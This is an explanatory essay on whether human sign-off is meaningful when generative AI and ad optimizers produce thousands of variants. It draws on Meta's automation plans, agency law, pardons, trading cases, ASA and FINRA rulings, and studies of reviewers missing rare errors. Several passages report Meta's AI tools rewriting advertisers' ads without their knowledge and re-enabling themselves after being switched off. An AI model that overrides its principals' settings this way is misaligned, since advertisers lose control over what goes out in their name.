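# What counts as meaningful human approval when AI produces thousands of variants

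## How one approval comes to cover thousands of outputs

Many organizations require a person to review and approve an advertisement, a message to customers or a trading order before it goes out. Generative AI, software that writes text and makes images on request, has increased how much one approval has to cover. From a single set of instructions, it can produce thousands of advertisements that differ in wording, picture or emphasis, faster than anyone can read them. Outputs that an AI system produces from the same instructions are called variants.

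Approval here means signing off, regardless of what the signer examined. A valid approval results in authorization, which means the output counts as something the signer permitted. The difference hardly matters when a manager reads one advertisement and signs it, but it matters a good deal when a manager signs once for 10,000 advertisements after reading twenty, or after reading none and looking only at a layout, a budget or a sales target.

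### One campaign, from brief to audience

Suppose a bank wants to advertise a savings account that pays 4 percent interest for the first six months and 1 percent after that. A marketing manager writes a brief covering the product, the rate and its conditions, the tone, the target customers and the budget. Someone could give approval at this point. The brief fits on a page and takes a few minutes to read, but no advertisement exists yet.

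The brief goes to the generator, the AI system that produces the variants. The manager may also supply a template, a fixed text or layout with slots that the generator fills differently each time. The bank's template might fix the bank's name and a line of legal text, and leave slots for the headline, the picture and one sentence about the account. A compliance officer could sign the template, again before any finished advertisement exists.

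The generator then returns 10,000 variants, of which 9,900 are accurate and 100 are misleading. Some of the misleading ones promise 4 percent without mentioning that the rate drops after six months, and others call the rate permanent. Nobody at the bank knows how many variants are misleading or which ones they are. This is the only point in the campaign when a person could read the actual advertisements before the public does.

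Reading all 10,000 advertisements at one minute each would take one person about 167 hours, or a little over four 40-hour weeks of doing nothing else. A minute is enough to read a short advertisement and compare it with the account's conditions, but not to discuss a doubtful phrase with a colleague. At three minutes each, the job would take 500 hours. If the bank wanted a new batch every week, four people reading full time at the one-minute pace would fall slightly further behind each week.

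The variants then go to the optimizer, the system that chooses which of them to show or use. It chooses by a measured score, which depends on the objective the bank has set, such as more clicks or new accounts. A person can sign off again when the bank chooses this objective and the price it will pay for each result. The optimizer tries variants on some viewers, counts the responses and moves the budget toward the variants that do better.

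The share of misleading variants in the batch is therefore a poor guide to how many people will see one. Suppose the campaign buys a million views. If the optimizer spread them evenly, about 10,000 would go to misleading advertisements. If it soon started showing one variant almost exclusively, and that variant was one of the 100 misleading ones, nearly all of the million views would go to a misleading advertisement.

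The chain ends with the audience. Two neighbors may see different advertisements for the same account, while the manager sees total views, clicks, accounts opened and money spent. The manager can then sign again to extend the campaign or raise its budget, or can stop it, but by then customers have read the advertisements and some have acted on them.

### Meta's plan to automate the chain

The bank is imaginary, but companies already sell most of its production line. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers a suite of automated campaign tools called Advantage+. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country, and pictures, videos and text. Meta's system determines who sees which version, where, and at what price. Software called Andromeda narrows tens of millions of candidate advertisements to thousands while a page loads,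 and a model called GEM ranks them. Under the automated audience setting, the advertiser's description of its target audience is only a suggestion, though location and minimum age remain practical boundaries.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Zuckerberg described where this was heading. He said that a business would state its objective and connect its bank account, and that "you don't need any creative [advertising content], you don't need any targeting demographic". The business would not need to measure anything either, only read the results Meta reported. He added that companies could still bring their own material. For those that did not, the brief would shrink to a goal and a price, and nobody would read an advertisement before its release unless someone restored that step.

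In a different conversation that year, Mark Zuckerberg spoke on stage with John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, about firms that have no creative agency and make their own advertisements. According to Stripe's transcript, *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, he said Meta would be able to come up with "4,000 different versions of your creative" for these firms, test them and find out which works best. He gave the number as a loose illustration of what was coming rather than a product specification.

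Still, Zuckerberg's figure of 4,000 can be compared with a documented one. According to Rijo, when Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in August 2022, the system automatically tested up to 150 creative combinations. At a minute each, one person could read 150 short advertisements in a morning, taking two and a half hours, but would need about 67 hours to read 4,000.

*The Wall Street Journal* made Meta's formal plan public in 2025, reporting that the company aimed to let brands create and target advertisements entirely with AI by the end of 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026*, an advertiser would submit a budget and either a product image or a web address. Meta's AI would produce the images, video and text, work out the audience, and choose between Facebook and Instagram. It would also vary the advertisement in real time, for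 instance by the viewer's location. Advertisements for savings accounts consist almost entirely of product descriptions and benefits, and Marc Langenfeld, head of media at the agency VaynerMedia APAC, told the magazine that AI still had trouble getting such things right.

By October 2026 Meta had built much of this, in pieces. In June it introduced what it called an end-to-end creative solution, which identifies which advertisements perform well, uses that evidence to generate new ones and tests them. Meta offered it first to select advertisers, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). In July, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported that more than 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI creative tools, and that the end-to-end Advantage+ products had passed an annual revenue rate of $75 billion. That is close to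 a third of Meta's annualized advertising revenue for that quarter. However, the figure measures revenue from automated campaigns, many of which may still use material that people made.

In October, Meta announced that its business assistant, a chat tool for advertisers, would gain the ability to generate creative elements, update targeting and change an ad's budget, according to Hutchinson in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*. These announcements do not include the full plan, which would let any advertiser turn a product image and a budget into a finished campaign in a single step.

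Changes to advertising tools are adding some chances for a person to intervene and removing others. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported in June that Meta was testing an approval workflow in which an advertiser's staff could comment and agree on changes to an advertisement inside the tool. The site also described a plan for sales campaigns in which AI would assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time from a product's title, price, availability and description. An approval workflow can hold a finished advertisement until someone has looked at it, but nobody would have time to review one assembled as the viewer's page loads.

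In August, Meta also stopped letting brands choose which of its apps show their ads, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (2026). Some advertisers have also found that Meta's tools made unwanted changes to their ads. Rijo describes the case of the online bookseller Bookshop.org in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026).

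Meta is the best-documented case, but TikTok, Pinterest, Snap, Reddit and X also offer automated campaign tools, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social’s automation race* (2026), and in many cases automation is the default. An advertiser who leaves the settings unchanged may therefore have accepted automation without anyone at the company consciously deciding to.

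### What a person can approve

The bank manager has 10,000 variants to approve before the launch date. The simplest option is to read and sign for each advertisement, so that a person checks the exact words customers will see. But this takes 167 hours, and the manager's attention may decline over that time.

Approving the template takes almost no time by comparison, because the manager reads the fixed text once and every variant contains it. But the manager doesn't read what the generator puts into the slots, and in the bank's campaign that is where the misleading claims are.

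The manager could instead examine a sample, a subset of the variants used to judge the whole batch. Examining 200 advertisements would take three hours and twenty minutes, and the manager would then have to infer whether the other 9,800 were acceptable.

A manager can also sign off without reading any advertisements. One way is to approve an objective, telling the optimizer to bring in as many new accounts as the budget allows and leaving the wording to the machine. This is essentially what Zuckerberg describes, with the business also supplying a payment method. Another way is to approve limits on what the system may do, such as spending no more than a certain sum each day, never stating the 4 percent rate without the six-month condition, and showing nothing to people under eighteen. Limits can rule out a misleading advertisement that nobody has foreseen, provided that someone has anticipated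 the kind of mistake it contains and the system can detect it.

These approvals differ in timing as much as in content. A person can read a sample, or the full batch, only after the generator has run. A person approves the template, the objective and the limits before it runs, so that approval is a kind of standing permission for outputs that do not exist yet. Businesses already use standing permissions routinely. In June, PPC Land reported on a system that lets people who make content for Instagram and Facebook opt in once, after which brands may run that content as advertisements without asking each time. In that system the content exists when its maker agrees, and only its uses are still to come, whereas the bank's manager would be approving the words themselves before they were written.

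A bank would probably combine several of these. It might fix the legal line in a template, set a daily spending limit, read a sample and give the optimizer an objective. Even with four signatures from three departments, one of the 10,000 advertisements could reach a customer without anyone at the bank having read it.

Trading firms face the same problem when they approve an algorithm that then sends thousands of orders to an exchange, within set limits, without a trader looking at each one. AI developers face it too when they choose how to score answers and then let the training process reward far more answers than people could read. Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI when there is too much work for people to check unaided, or the work is too difficult.

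Suppose the manager signed in good faith, and a customer moved her savings because of one of the 100 misleading advertisements, which the manager never saw. Did the manager authorize that advertisement, and does the answer depend on whether the manager signed off on a template, a sample, an objective or a set of limits?

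## When a person has authorized an output they never saw

One possible answer is that the bank manager authorized all 10,000 advertisements, including the 100 misleading ones. The argument for it takes three lines:

1. Whoever knowingly adopts a rule authorizes every instance of that rule.
2. Each variant is an instance of a rule that the manager adopted.
3. So the manager authorized each variant.

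Everyday practice supports the idea that adopting a rule is enough to authorize the outputs it produces. A tenant who sets up a monthly payment to a landlord authorizes the eleventh payment even without thinking about it that month. A manager who signs a form letter with blanks for the customer's name and balance authorizes the copy each customer receives. Anyone with the letter and the customer list could write out every copy in advance, so the manager loses nothing by not doing so.

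### Results that nobody could foresee

Rules can also produce unexpected outputs. Suppose the form letter takes the interest rate from a database, and a typing error there turns 4 percent into 40. The letter follows the rule, yet it would be odd to say that the manager authorized an offer of 40 percent. The manager signed for the correct rate, whatever it was, and had no reason to suspect the database. A defender of the argument could say that the manager authorized the offer and merely regrets it, but then authorization would cover anything a faulty system prints above a signature. The word would no longer distinguish what a person permitted from what went out in that person's name.

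This example is consistent with a weaker premise, that adopting a rule authorizes only the kinds of result that the person could reasonably expect from it and was willing to accept. The person could expect the rent in month eleven but not the 40 percent. The bank example shows why willingness also matters. Anyone who has used a text generator knows that it sometimes drops a condition or overstates a benefit, so the manager could expect a few bad advertisements without being able to point to one. But expecting a mistake is different from permitting it, just as a publisher expects misprints in a long book and authorizes none of them. Foreseeing mistakes does affect how carefully the publisher should check, but that is a matter of who is responsible for an output, whether or not they approved it.

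### Instructions that leave the words open

The claim that every variant is an instance of the rule has a different weakness, which is that "instance" can mean either an output that complies with the rule or any output produced by applying it. Copies of a form letter are instances in both senses unless there is a malfunction. A generator's outputs may be instances only in the second sense, because the brief does not determine the words. A vast number of different advertisements would fit the bank's brief, and the generator also produces some that do not.

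The brief stated that the 4 percent rate lasts six months. An advertisement that calls the rate permanent contradicts the brief, so it is an instance only in the sense that the generator produced it from that brief. Adopting a rule does not authorize outputs that break it. The argument covers the misleading advertisements only if "instance" means an output that complies with the brief in one premise and any output produced from it in the other.

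The case is different if the manager tells a copywriter to "write whatever sells". A false promise of a permanent 4 percent might sell very well and so comply with the literal instruction, which means a careless manager seems to have authorized more than a careful one. But the careless manager also knew less about where the instruction would lead, and the argument was about people who adopt a rule knowingly. A competent copywriter would also observe unstated limits, such as obeying the law. An optimizer that maximizes clicks applies no such limits unless someone has built them in.

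### What an agent may do without asking

Courts have long had to decide what loose instructions permit. In agency law, a person who acts on someone else's behalf is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. American judges often turn to a summary of this law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal does not need to have seen a result to have authorized it. The agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wants this done.

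Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces a further provision that extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. In the textbook's examples, a driver who takes a package across the country for someone may buy gasoline on that person's behalf. An agent whom Paul hires to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but not one with a clause that sends Paul's old claims over school bullying to arbitration. No reasonable agent would think that Paul also wanted to give up his right to a trial over something unrelated.

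DeMott explains in *Ratification* that a principal need not consent to each deal separately, and can even consent in advance to everything an agent does on the principal's behalf. DeMott was the Restatement's Reporter, the scholar in charge of drafting it.

The law requires more specific consent when an agent's act would otherwise be disloyal, for instance when an agent hired to sell a house wants to buy it. The agent must disclose the material facts, and the principal must consent either to that transaction or to a specified type of transaction that could reasonably come up in the ordinary course of the work. A bank could adopt a similar scale, in which general permission covers a new background picture but someone must approve each new claim about the interest rate.

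Authority also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. If the bank cuts its opening rate to 3 percent on Tuesday, Monday's permission to advertise 4 percent no longer holds, even if nobody has withdrawn it.

Whether an agent could reasonably believe an act was authorized also depends partly on whether the principal knew of similar acts before and let them pass. If a bank finds 100 misleading advertisements in one batch and orders the next batch without changing anything, it will be harder for the bank to argue that it permitted only accurate ones.

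These rules apply to the generator only by analogy, because an agent under the Restatement is a person who agrees to act and owes the principal loyalty, and software can do neither. The bank can still use the test by asking whether a competent copywriter with this brief would reasonably have believed that the bank wanted a given advertisement. The copywriter would reasonably have believed this of the 9,900 accurate advertisements, but not of the 100 misleading ones.

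### Approval after the fact

A manager could also approve the advertisements after they have run, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018) defines this as affirming an earlier act, which gives the act the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start.

Because ratification has such a strong effect, the person ratifying has to know what they are accepting. According to DeMott, the principal must know all the material facts and must specify the conduct, so an open-ended approval has no effect. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, also requires the principal to have made a conscious decision to approve.

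DeMott illustrates the point with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same sum from a state bar fund that compensates clients, and the other side's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment. The court held that keeping the payment did not clearly amount to ratification. Nothing in the paperwork the client had signed indicated that it would.

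The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to mass advertising in 2018. AC Referral had bought lists of phone numbers and sent text advertisements that broke US telemarketing law. Flemming Kristensen, a recipient, sued three lenders and two marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified the texts. Writing for the court in *Kristensen v Credit Payment Servs Inc*, Ikuta (2018) said that four of the five could not have ratified them, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth, Click Media, had a contract with AC Referral, but there was no evidence that it knew of the unlawful texts or, as the National Law Review reported, that it knew anything that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

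By that standard, a bank manager who sees only total views, clicks and new accounts, and extends the campaign because of them, has not ratified the misleading advertisements. If customers then complain that their rate dropped without warning, the manager has a reason to check the advertisements, and ignorance is a much weaker defense if the manager renews the campaign without checking.

The bank would also have trouble keeping the new customers while disowning the sales pitch. DeMott notes that keeping a benefit can be evidence of consent. A principal who ratifies a contract also takes on the legal consequences of the unauthorized statements that persuaded the other side to sign.

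### Pardons signed by machine

A dispute over presidential pardons involves the same difference between approving a rule and approving its results. President Joe Biden granted clemency to more than 1,500 people in his last weeks in office, according to Fox News' *Biden claims he made 'every single one' of the clemency decisions*, and his aides used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a person's signature, for many of the documents. President Donald Trump has called the decisions "void, vacant", and his supporters allege that aides issued pardons without Biden's knowledge, according to PolitiFact. In a 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, quoted by NewsNation, Biden said, "I made every decision".

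The *Times* reported that, for the large categories, Biden discussed possible criteria at length and then signed off on the standards for deciding who qualified, without approving each name. The lists went through revisions. According to a passage quoted in The Washington Times (2025), his staff waited for the final version and ran it through the autopen instead of asking him to sign each revision.

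Signing by machine is the least difficult issue. The Justice Department has accepted autopen signatures on laws and pardons for decades, under presidents of both parties. An autopen adds nothing to a document's content, so a president who approves a list and tells an aide to sign it by autopen has authorized what is on it.

The standards are harder to assess. Suppose a standard covered everyone convicted of a certain offense who had served at least ten years. Two aides working separately from the same records would produce the same list, so the president's approval of the standard would cover each name, much as signing a form letter covers each copy. But if the standard covered everyone who had shown real remorse, the aides would have to decide who qualified. His approval would then cover the names only if he had also delegated that judgment to them.

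The same test applies to the revisions. Removing someone whose record turned out not to meet the standard carries out the president's decision, while relaxing the standard to let someone in replaces that decision.

In an opinion piece, The Washington Times argued that the pardon power is absolute unless the president was unaware of the autopen's use or did not approve it, and that the *Times* report showed this was the case. The quoted passage does not establish that. It describes a president who did not approve every name, but he could still have known that pardons were going out and on what terms. The passage also does not resolve the dispute over pardons for prominent individuals, such as the lawmakers who investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Approving a category cannot replace a decision about a particular person whom the president meant to single out, so that dispute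 is about whether Biden personally made the choice.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

In April 2017, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold the cryptocurrency ether on Quoine's exchange for about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set 10 bitcoin as the price to use when the exchange's list of open orders was empty or very thin. This ensured that the program always had a price and protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

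Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, and the list of orders shrank. Its platform then automatically closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was Boonen's. Quoine canceled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, trading programs concluded the contracts before either side knew about them, so it was unclear whose knowledge mattered. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked to the programmer's knowledge because the programs were deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, so the programs could do only what someone had programmed them to do.

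The judges considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades went through, a period that would also cover someone who learns of a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court found that he didn't know this and wasn't trying to take advantage of it.

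The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about a term of the contract. The parties had chosen to trade through algorithms, which gave them no chance to review a contract before it took effect, and the court declined to let them review it afterward. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed a court to set such a contract aside if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person.

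The judgment supports the idea that people who adopt an automated procedure accept results they did not foresee, at least while the software stays within its programmed parameters. The court drew on an English case about insurers who let software issue policies using criteria they had set. Each policy bound the insurer before the insurer knew it existed.

However, Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin himself and failed to foresee the situation in which it would be used. Nobody at the bank chose the word "permanent". A court could examine what the manager who wrote the brief or the engineers who trained the generator had in mind, and find no decision about that word.

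*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic AI system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. Randomness is only part of the difficulty. An engineer could in principle make a generator always return the same advertisement for the same brief, but still nobody would have decided on the wording.

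*Quoine* also concerned whether the trades were binding, which is a different question from whether anyone had permitted them. A market works badly if traders can escape a completed deal by citing beliefs the other side didn't know about. This is a good reason to hold people to a result, even one they would have refused if asked.

### Whether the approver could have changed anything

An approval can also be empty because the person who gave it had no real influence on what happened. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) identifies four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system effectively. The bank's manager can serve as a test case for each condition.

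- **Causal power:** the manager must be able to make a relevant difference, for example by holding back the batch. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the manager must know enough about the risk and what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary, but someone who has no idea that the generator sometimes drops conditions does not know enough.
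- **Self-control:** the manager must be able to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can defeat this, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the manager must want to reduce the risk. A bonus for every new account pulls the other way.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and their oversight is effective if they also have fitting intentions. A manager who notices the misleading advertisements and releases them for the bonus is therefore responsible, but their oversight is ineffective. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions are more useful for identifying empty approvals than for confirming sound ones.

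Another account starts from autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One of them, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behavior would change if those reasons or facts changed.

An image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone gave it a picture of a husky in the snow. An optimizer could fail in the same way. It might stop showing advertisements that call the 4 percent rate permanent only because they were getting fewer clicks, and bring them back as soon as the clicks recovered.

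The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as it does for a drunk driver who could not drive safely at the time of the crash but had chosen to drink. If the bank's manager had chosen both the number of advertisements and the deadline, it would not be much of an excuse to say, even truthfully, that nobody could read 10,000 of them by Friday.

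Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who want a human decision shortly before every attack. They hold that a person can have control through a well-designed system, even at a distance in time. By the same reasoning, approving a brief or a set of limits could give a manager real control over advertisements they never read, provided the system reliably follows the reasons behind the brief or limits. Putting a person in the process is not enough by itself, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues about systems that operate at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

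European data-protection law has a more practical test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve", because under regulators' 2018 guidance the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Most advertisements fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too slight, but the bank could borrow the test. A manager who may sign for the batch, but may not delay it or remove anything from it, is only recording someone else's decision.

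### Answering for advertisements that nobody approved

Someone can be held responsible for an advertisement they didn't authorize, as rulings by the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) show. In December 2022, an advertisement for the clothing company Stripe & Stare appeared on a gaming website. It showed a model in an unbuttoned pajama top that exposed part of her chest. The company said that its marketing agency had used Performance Max, Google's automated campaign tool, and that the tool had selected the image. The ASA ruled that the advertisement objectified the model. It noted that the company would have supplied the image, but said that advertisers were primarily responsible "regardless".

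Unlike Stripe & Stare, which had provided the picture, the e-cigarette seller Golden Vape had provided only a product listing on eBay. An outside company, Shoparade, turned the listing into a Google advertisement, though UK rules barred advertising the product that way. The ASA accepted that Golden Vape had not contributed to the advertisement or known about it, but as the marketer, Golden Vape was still responsible for making sure its advertising followed the rules.

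Golden Vape in a sense adopted a rule when it accepted eBay's user agreement, which required sellers to let third parties use their listings for advertising. Sellers could not opt out, and nobody notified them when an advertisement appeared, so accepting those terms is a poor example of knowingly adopting a rule. The regulator did not need to treat it as one, because Golden Vape's duty came from its position as the marketer.

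In another case involving eBay listings, Genie, a marketing partner of eBay, told the ASA that it had not manually reviewed its advertisements because there were so many products, but it accepted that one of the advertisements had broken the rules on harm and offense. The regulator's *AI and Deepfakes* advises advertisers to check AI outputs and warns that automating a campaign does not remove responsibility. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds the same principle in a ruling against the clothing brand Superdry. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, also holds firms responsible for messages that AI writes.

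A person can also authorize an output without bearing most of the blame for its errors. If the bank's product team gives the manager the wrong interest rate and the manager approves an advertisement that states it, the manager has authorized the advertisement. Most of the blame belongs to the product team, unless the manager had reason to doubt the figure.

Recent complaints about Meta show how easily the two ideas can be confused. In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*, Brie Read, chief executive of the clothing brand Snag Tights, said that Meta's tools had altered the company's ads without its knowledge. The outdoor retailer REI was criticized for an Instagram ad that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in the AI feature responsible, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*. Business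 Insider reported in 2025 that Meta's system had replaced an ad showing a man in True Classic clothing with an AI-generated picture of an elderly woman.

Some agencies say switching the tools off did not work for long. Meghan Kelly, who runs the agency Formada Social, wrote that AI features turned back on even when her staff copied approved advertisements, and that these features "override decisions that were already made". Snag wrote that it had opted out of every AI feature it could.

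Meta spokesperson Simone Levien told Marketing Brew that advertisers can opt out of AI creative testing at any time, that the tests use a small share of views, and that advertisers "are always in control". According to The Next Web, another spokesperson pointed to Meta's terms, which make advertisers responsible for reviewing what its AI produces.

These replies address different questions. Meta's terms can make an advertiser responsible for reviewing an image, but they do not show that the advertiser permitted it. Whether the advertiser was in control depends on whether it knew the feature was on and whether turning it off worked. A switch that resets itself comes close to the pseudo-option Sterz and colleagues describe. However, the complaints come from dissatisfied customers and do not show how often such resets happen. Meta also eventually turned off AI testing on Snag's account when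 the company asked.

### Whether liability is enough

There is a good case for holding the bank liable for a misleading advertisement whether or not anyone there authorized it, and such a rule may make it seem pointless to ask who approved what. If the bank had to compensate every customer who lost money because of the advertisement, it would have a reason to take sensible precautions, and nobody would have to reconstruct what the manager knew on the day of the launch. The bank could not blame the generator, and the business that profited from the campaign would bear the cost.

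But liability usually takes effect after the harm. Stripe & Stare told the ASA that it had used its image for 12 months without other complaints, and the ASA eventually ordered that the advertisement must not appear again in that form. The threat of a penalty can prevent harm only if it leads someone to act earlier, for instance by checking the variants, restricting the generator or delaying the launch. It gives the bank a reason to set up a good approval process but doesn't specify what that process should contain.

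Liability can also fall on someone who had no control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity as well. They warn that holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

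The objection applies less strongly to a bank than to its employees. A bank can buy insurance, set money aside for claims or decide not to use the generator. An employee who is told to sign off on 10,000 advertisements with one hour left before the launch can do none of these things. Small businesses may be closer to the employee's position. Golden Vape, for example, could have avoided eBay's advertising terms only by selling somewhere else.

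Making someone formally responsible may not even make that person feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash. This does not show that they were less careful, but it is a reason to doubt that the bank would get a more conscientious reviewer simply by putting the manager's name on the approval form. If the bank wants the manager to answer personally for the 100 misleading advertisements, it has to give the manager a realistic way to find them and the power to stop them.

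## Approving every output, or only the risky ones

The most direct way to make sure someone has seen each advertisement is to require a signature on every one. FINRA's Rule 2210 already requires something similar of US brokerage firms. A registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them.

FINRA's *Communications with the Public* (2026) defines a retail communication as a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, and firms have more freedom in how they supervise it. Both must be fair and balanced, with no false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

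The rule would not apply to the bank's campaign, because the bank is not a broker and a savings account is not a security. If the bank adopted it voluntarily, a compliance officer would have to sign 10,000 times before the launch.

The 25-customer threshold would also be hard to apply. An optimizer might show one variant to 20 people, drop it, and show another to 200,000. If each variant counts as a separate message, the first is correspondence and the second needs a signature in advance, but the firm can't tell which variants need one until the optimizer has run. FINRA mentions a similar difficulty, that the right level of supervision for an AI-generated message depends partly on how widely the firm distributes it. The speed and volume of AI output make this harder.

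### Errors that survive a signature

Firms must file some of their retail communications with FINRA, but they don't have to refile a template if they have only updated its statistics. FINRA's staff review each filing and tell the firm whether it meets the standards. Since a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, the results give a rough idea of what principals miss.

From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10 percent of them noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms filed before first use, 24 percent were noncompliant.

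The 10 percent is roughly 17,000 communications that customers could already have seen. Firms generally have 10 business days after first use to file, and in 2025 FINRA's staff took another 15 business days on average to review such a filing. A misleading claim could run for five weeks before FINRA objected. In 2023, when the average review took 38 business days, it could have run for more than nine weeks.

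However, FINRA's term "noncompliant" includes technical violations, so the share of filings that would actually mislead a customer is probably lower. The filings are also far from a random sample of what brokers publish, because they include only communications that firms are required to file. About 150,000 of them were about mutual funds and other investment companies. A small number of firms did most of the filing. The average across 593 firms was 299 filings, but the median was only eight.

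New firms account for about four fifths of the noncompliant filings in the pre-use group. In their first year, they must file widely distributed retail communications at least 10 days before using them, and 889 of these 1,295 filings, or 69 percent, were noncompliant. Without these first-year filings, the group's noncompliance rate would fall from 24 percent to about 6 percent, lower than the rate for communications filed after use.

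The figures also exclude drafts that principals corrected or rejected. A principal who stopped nine bad advertisements and let a tenth through would appear in the data only because of the tenth, so the data cannot show how much harm the signatures prevent. The data do show that many errors remain after a qualified person has signed, and there is no reason to expect a better result when that person has 10,000 AI-written variants to review.

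### Looking for one bad advertisement in a hundred

In the bank's batch, 99 out of every 100 advertisements are accurate. This makes the inaccurate ones harder for the reviewer to catch, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

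One in a hundred of the bank's advertisements is misleading, too. If the compliance officer missed 30 percent of those, 30 misleading advertisements would go out after 167 hours of reading. This is only an illustration, because checking a sentence about an interest rate is different from spotting a hammer. It may even be harder, since many of these advertisements mislead by leaving something out.

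Some of these misses may be easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. This suggests that some errors came from pressing "no" out of habit, a moment before noticing the target. An undo button would help a reviewer who made that kind of slip, but not one who never noticed the missing condition.

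Experts also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to a breast-screening service's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same mammograms as a separate set, half of them cancers, they missed 12 percent. The images were the same both times, so the rarity of cancer in ordinary screening is the likely reason for the difference.

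### Signing by habit

The people in these experiments were at least trying to look, but a reviewer with a long queue and a button that approves everything in it may stop looking altogether.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's 2023 ProPublica article, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, describes such a case at Cigna, a US health insurer. A computer system flagged claims whose diagnosis was not one that Cigna accepted for the test or procedure, and company doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took about ten seconds.

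Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it reviewed claims only after patients had received their care. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added no medical judgment to the computer's rejections, though many of those may have been correct under Cigna's rules. At 1.2 seconds each, the bank's compliance officer could sign for all 10,000 advertisements in three hours and twenty minutes.

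People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, also have to give many approvals. A coding agent may need permission each time it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Saying yes this often could become a habit, but the figure alone does not show that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

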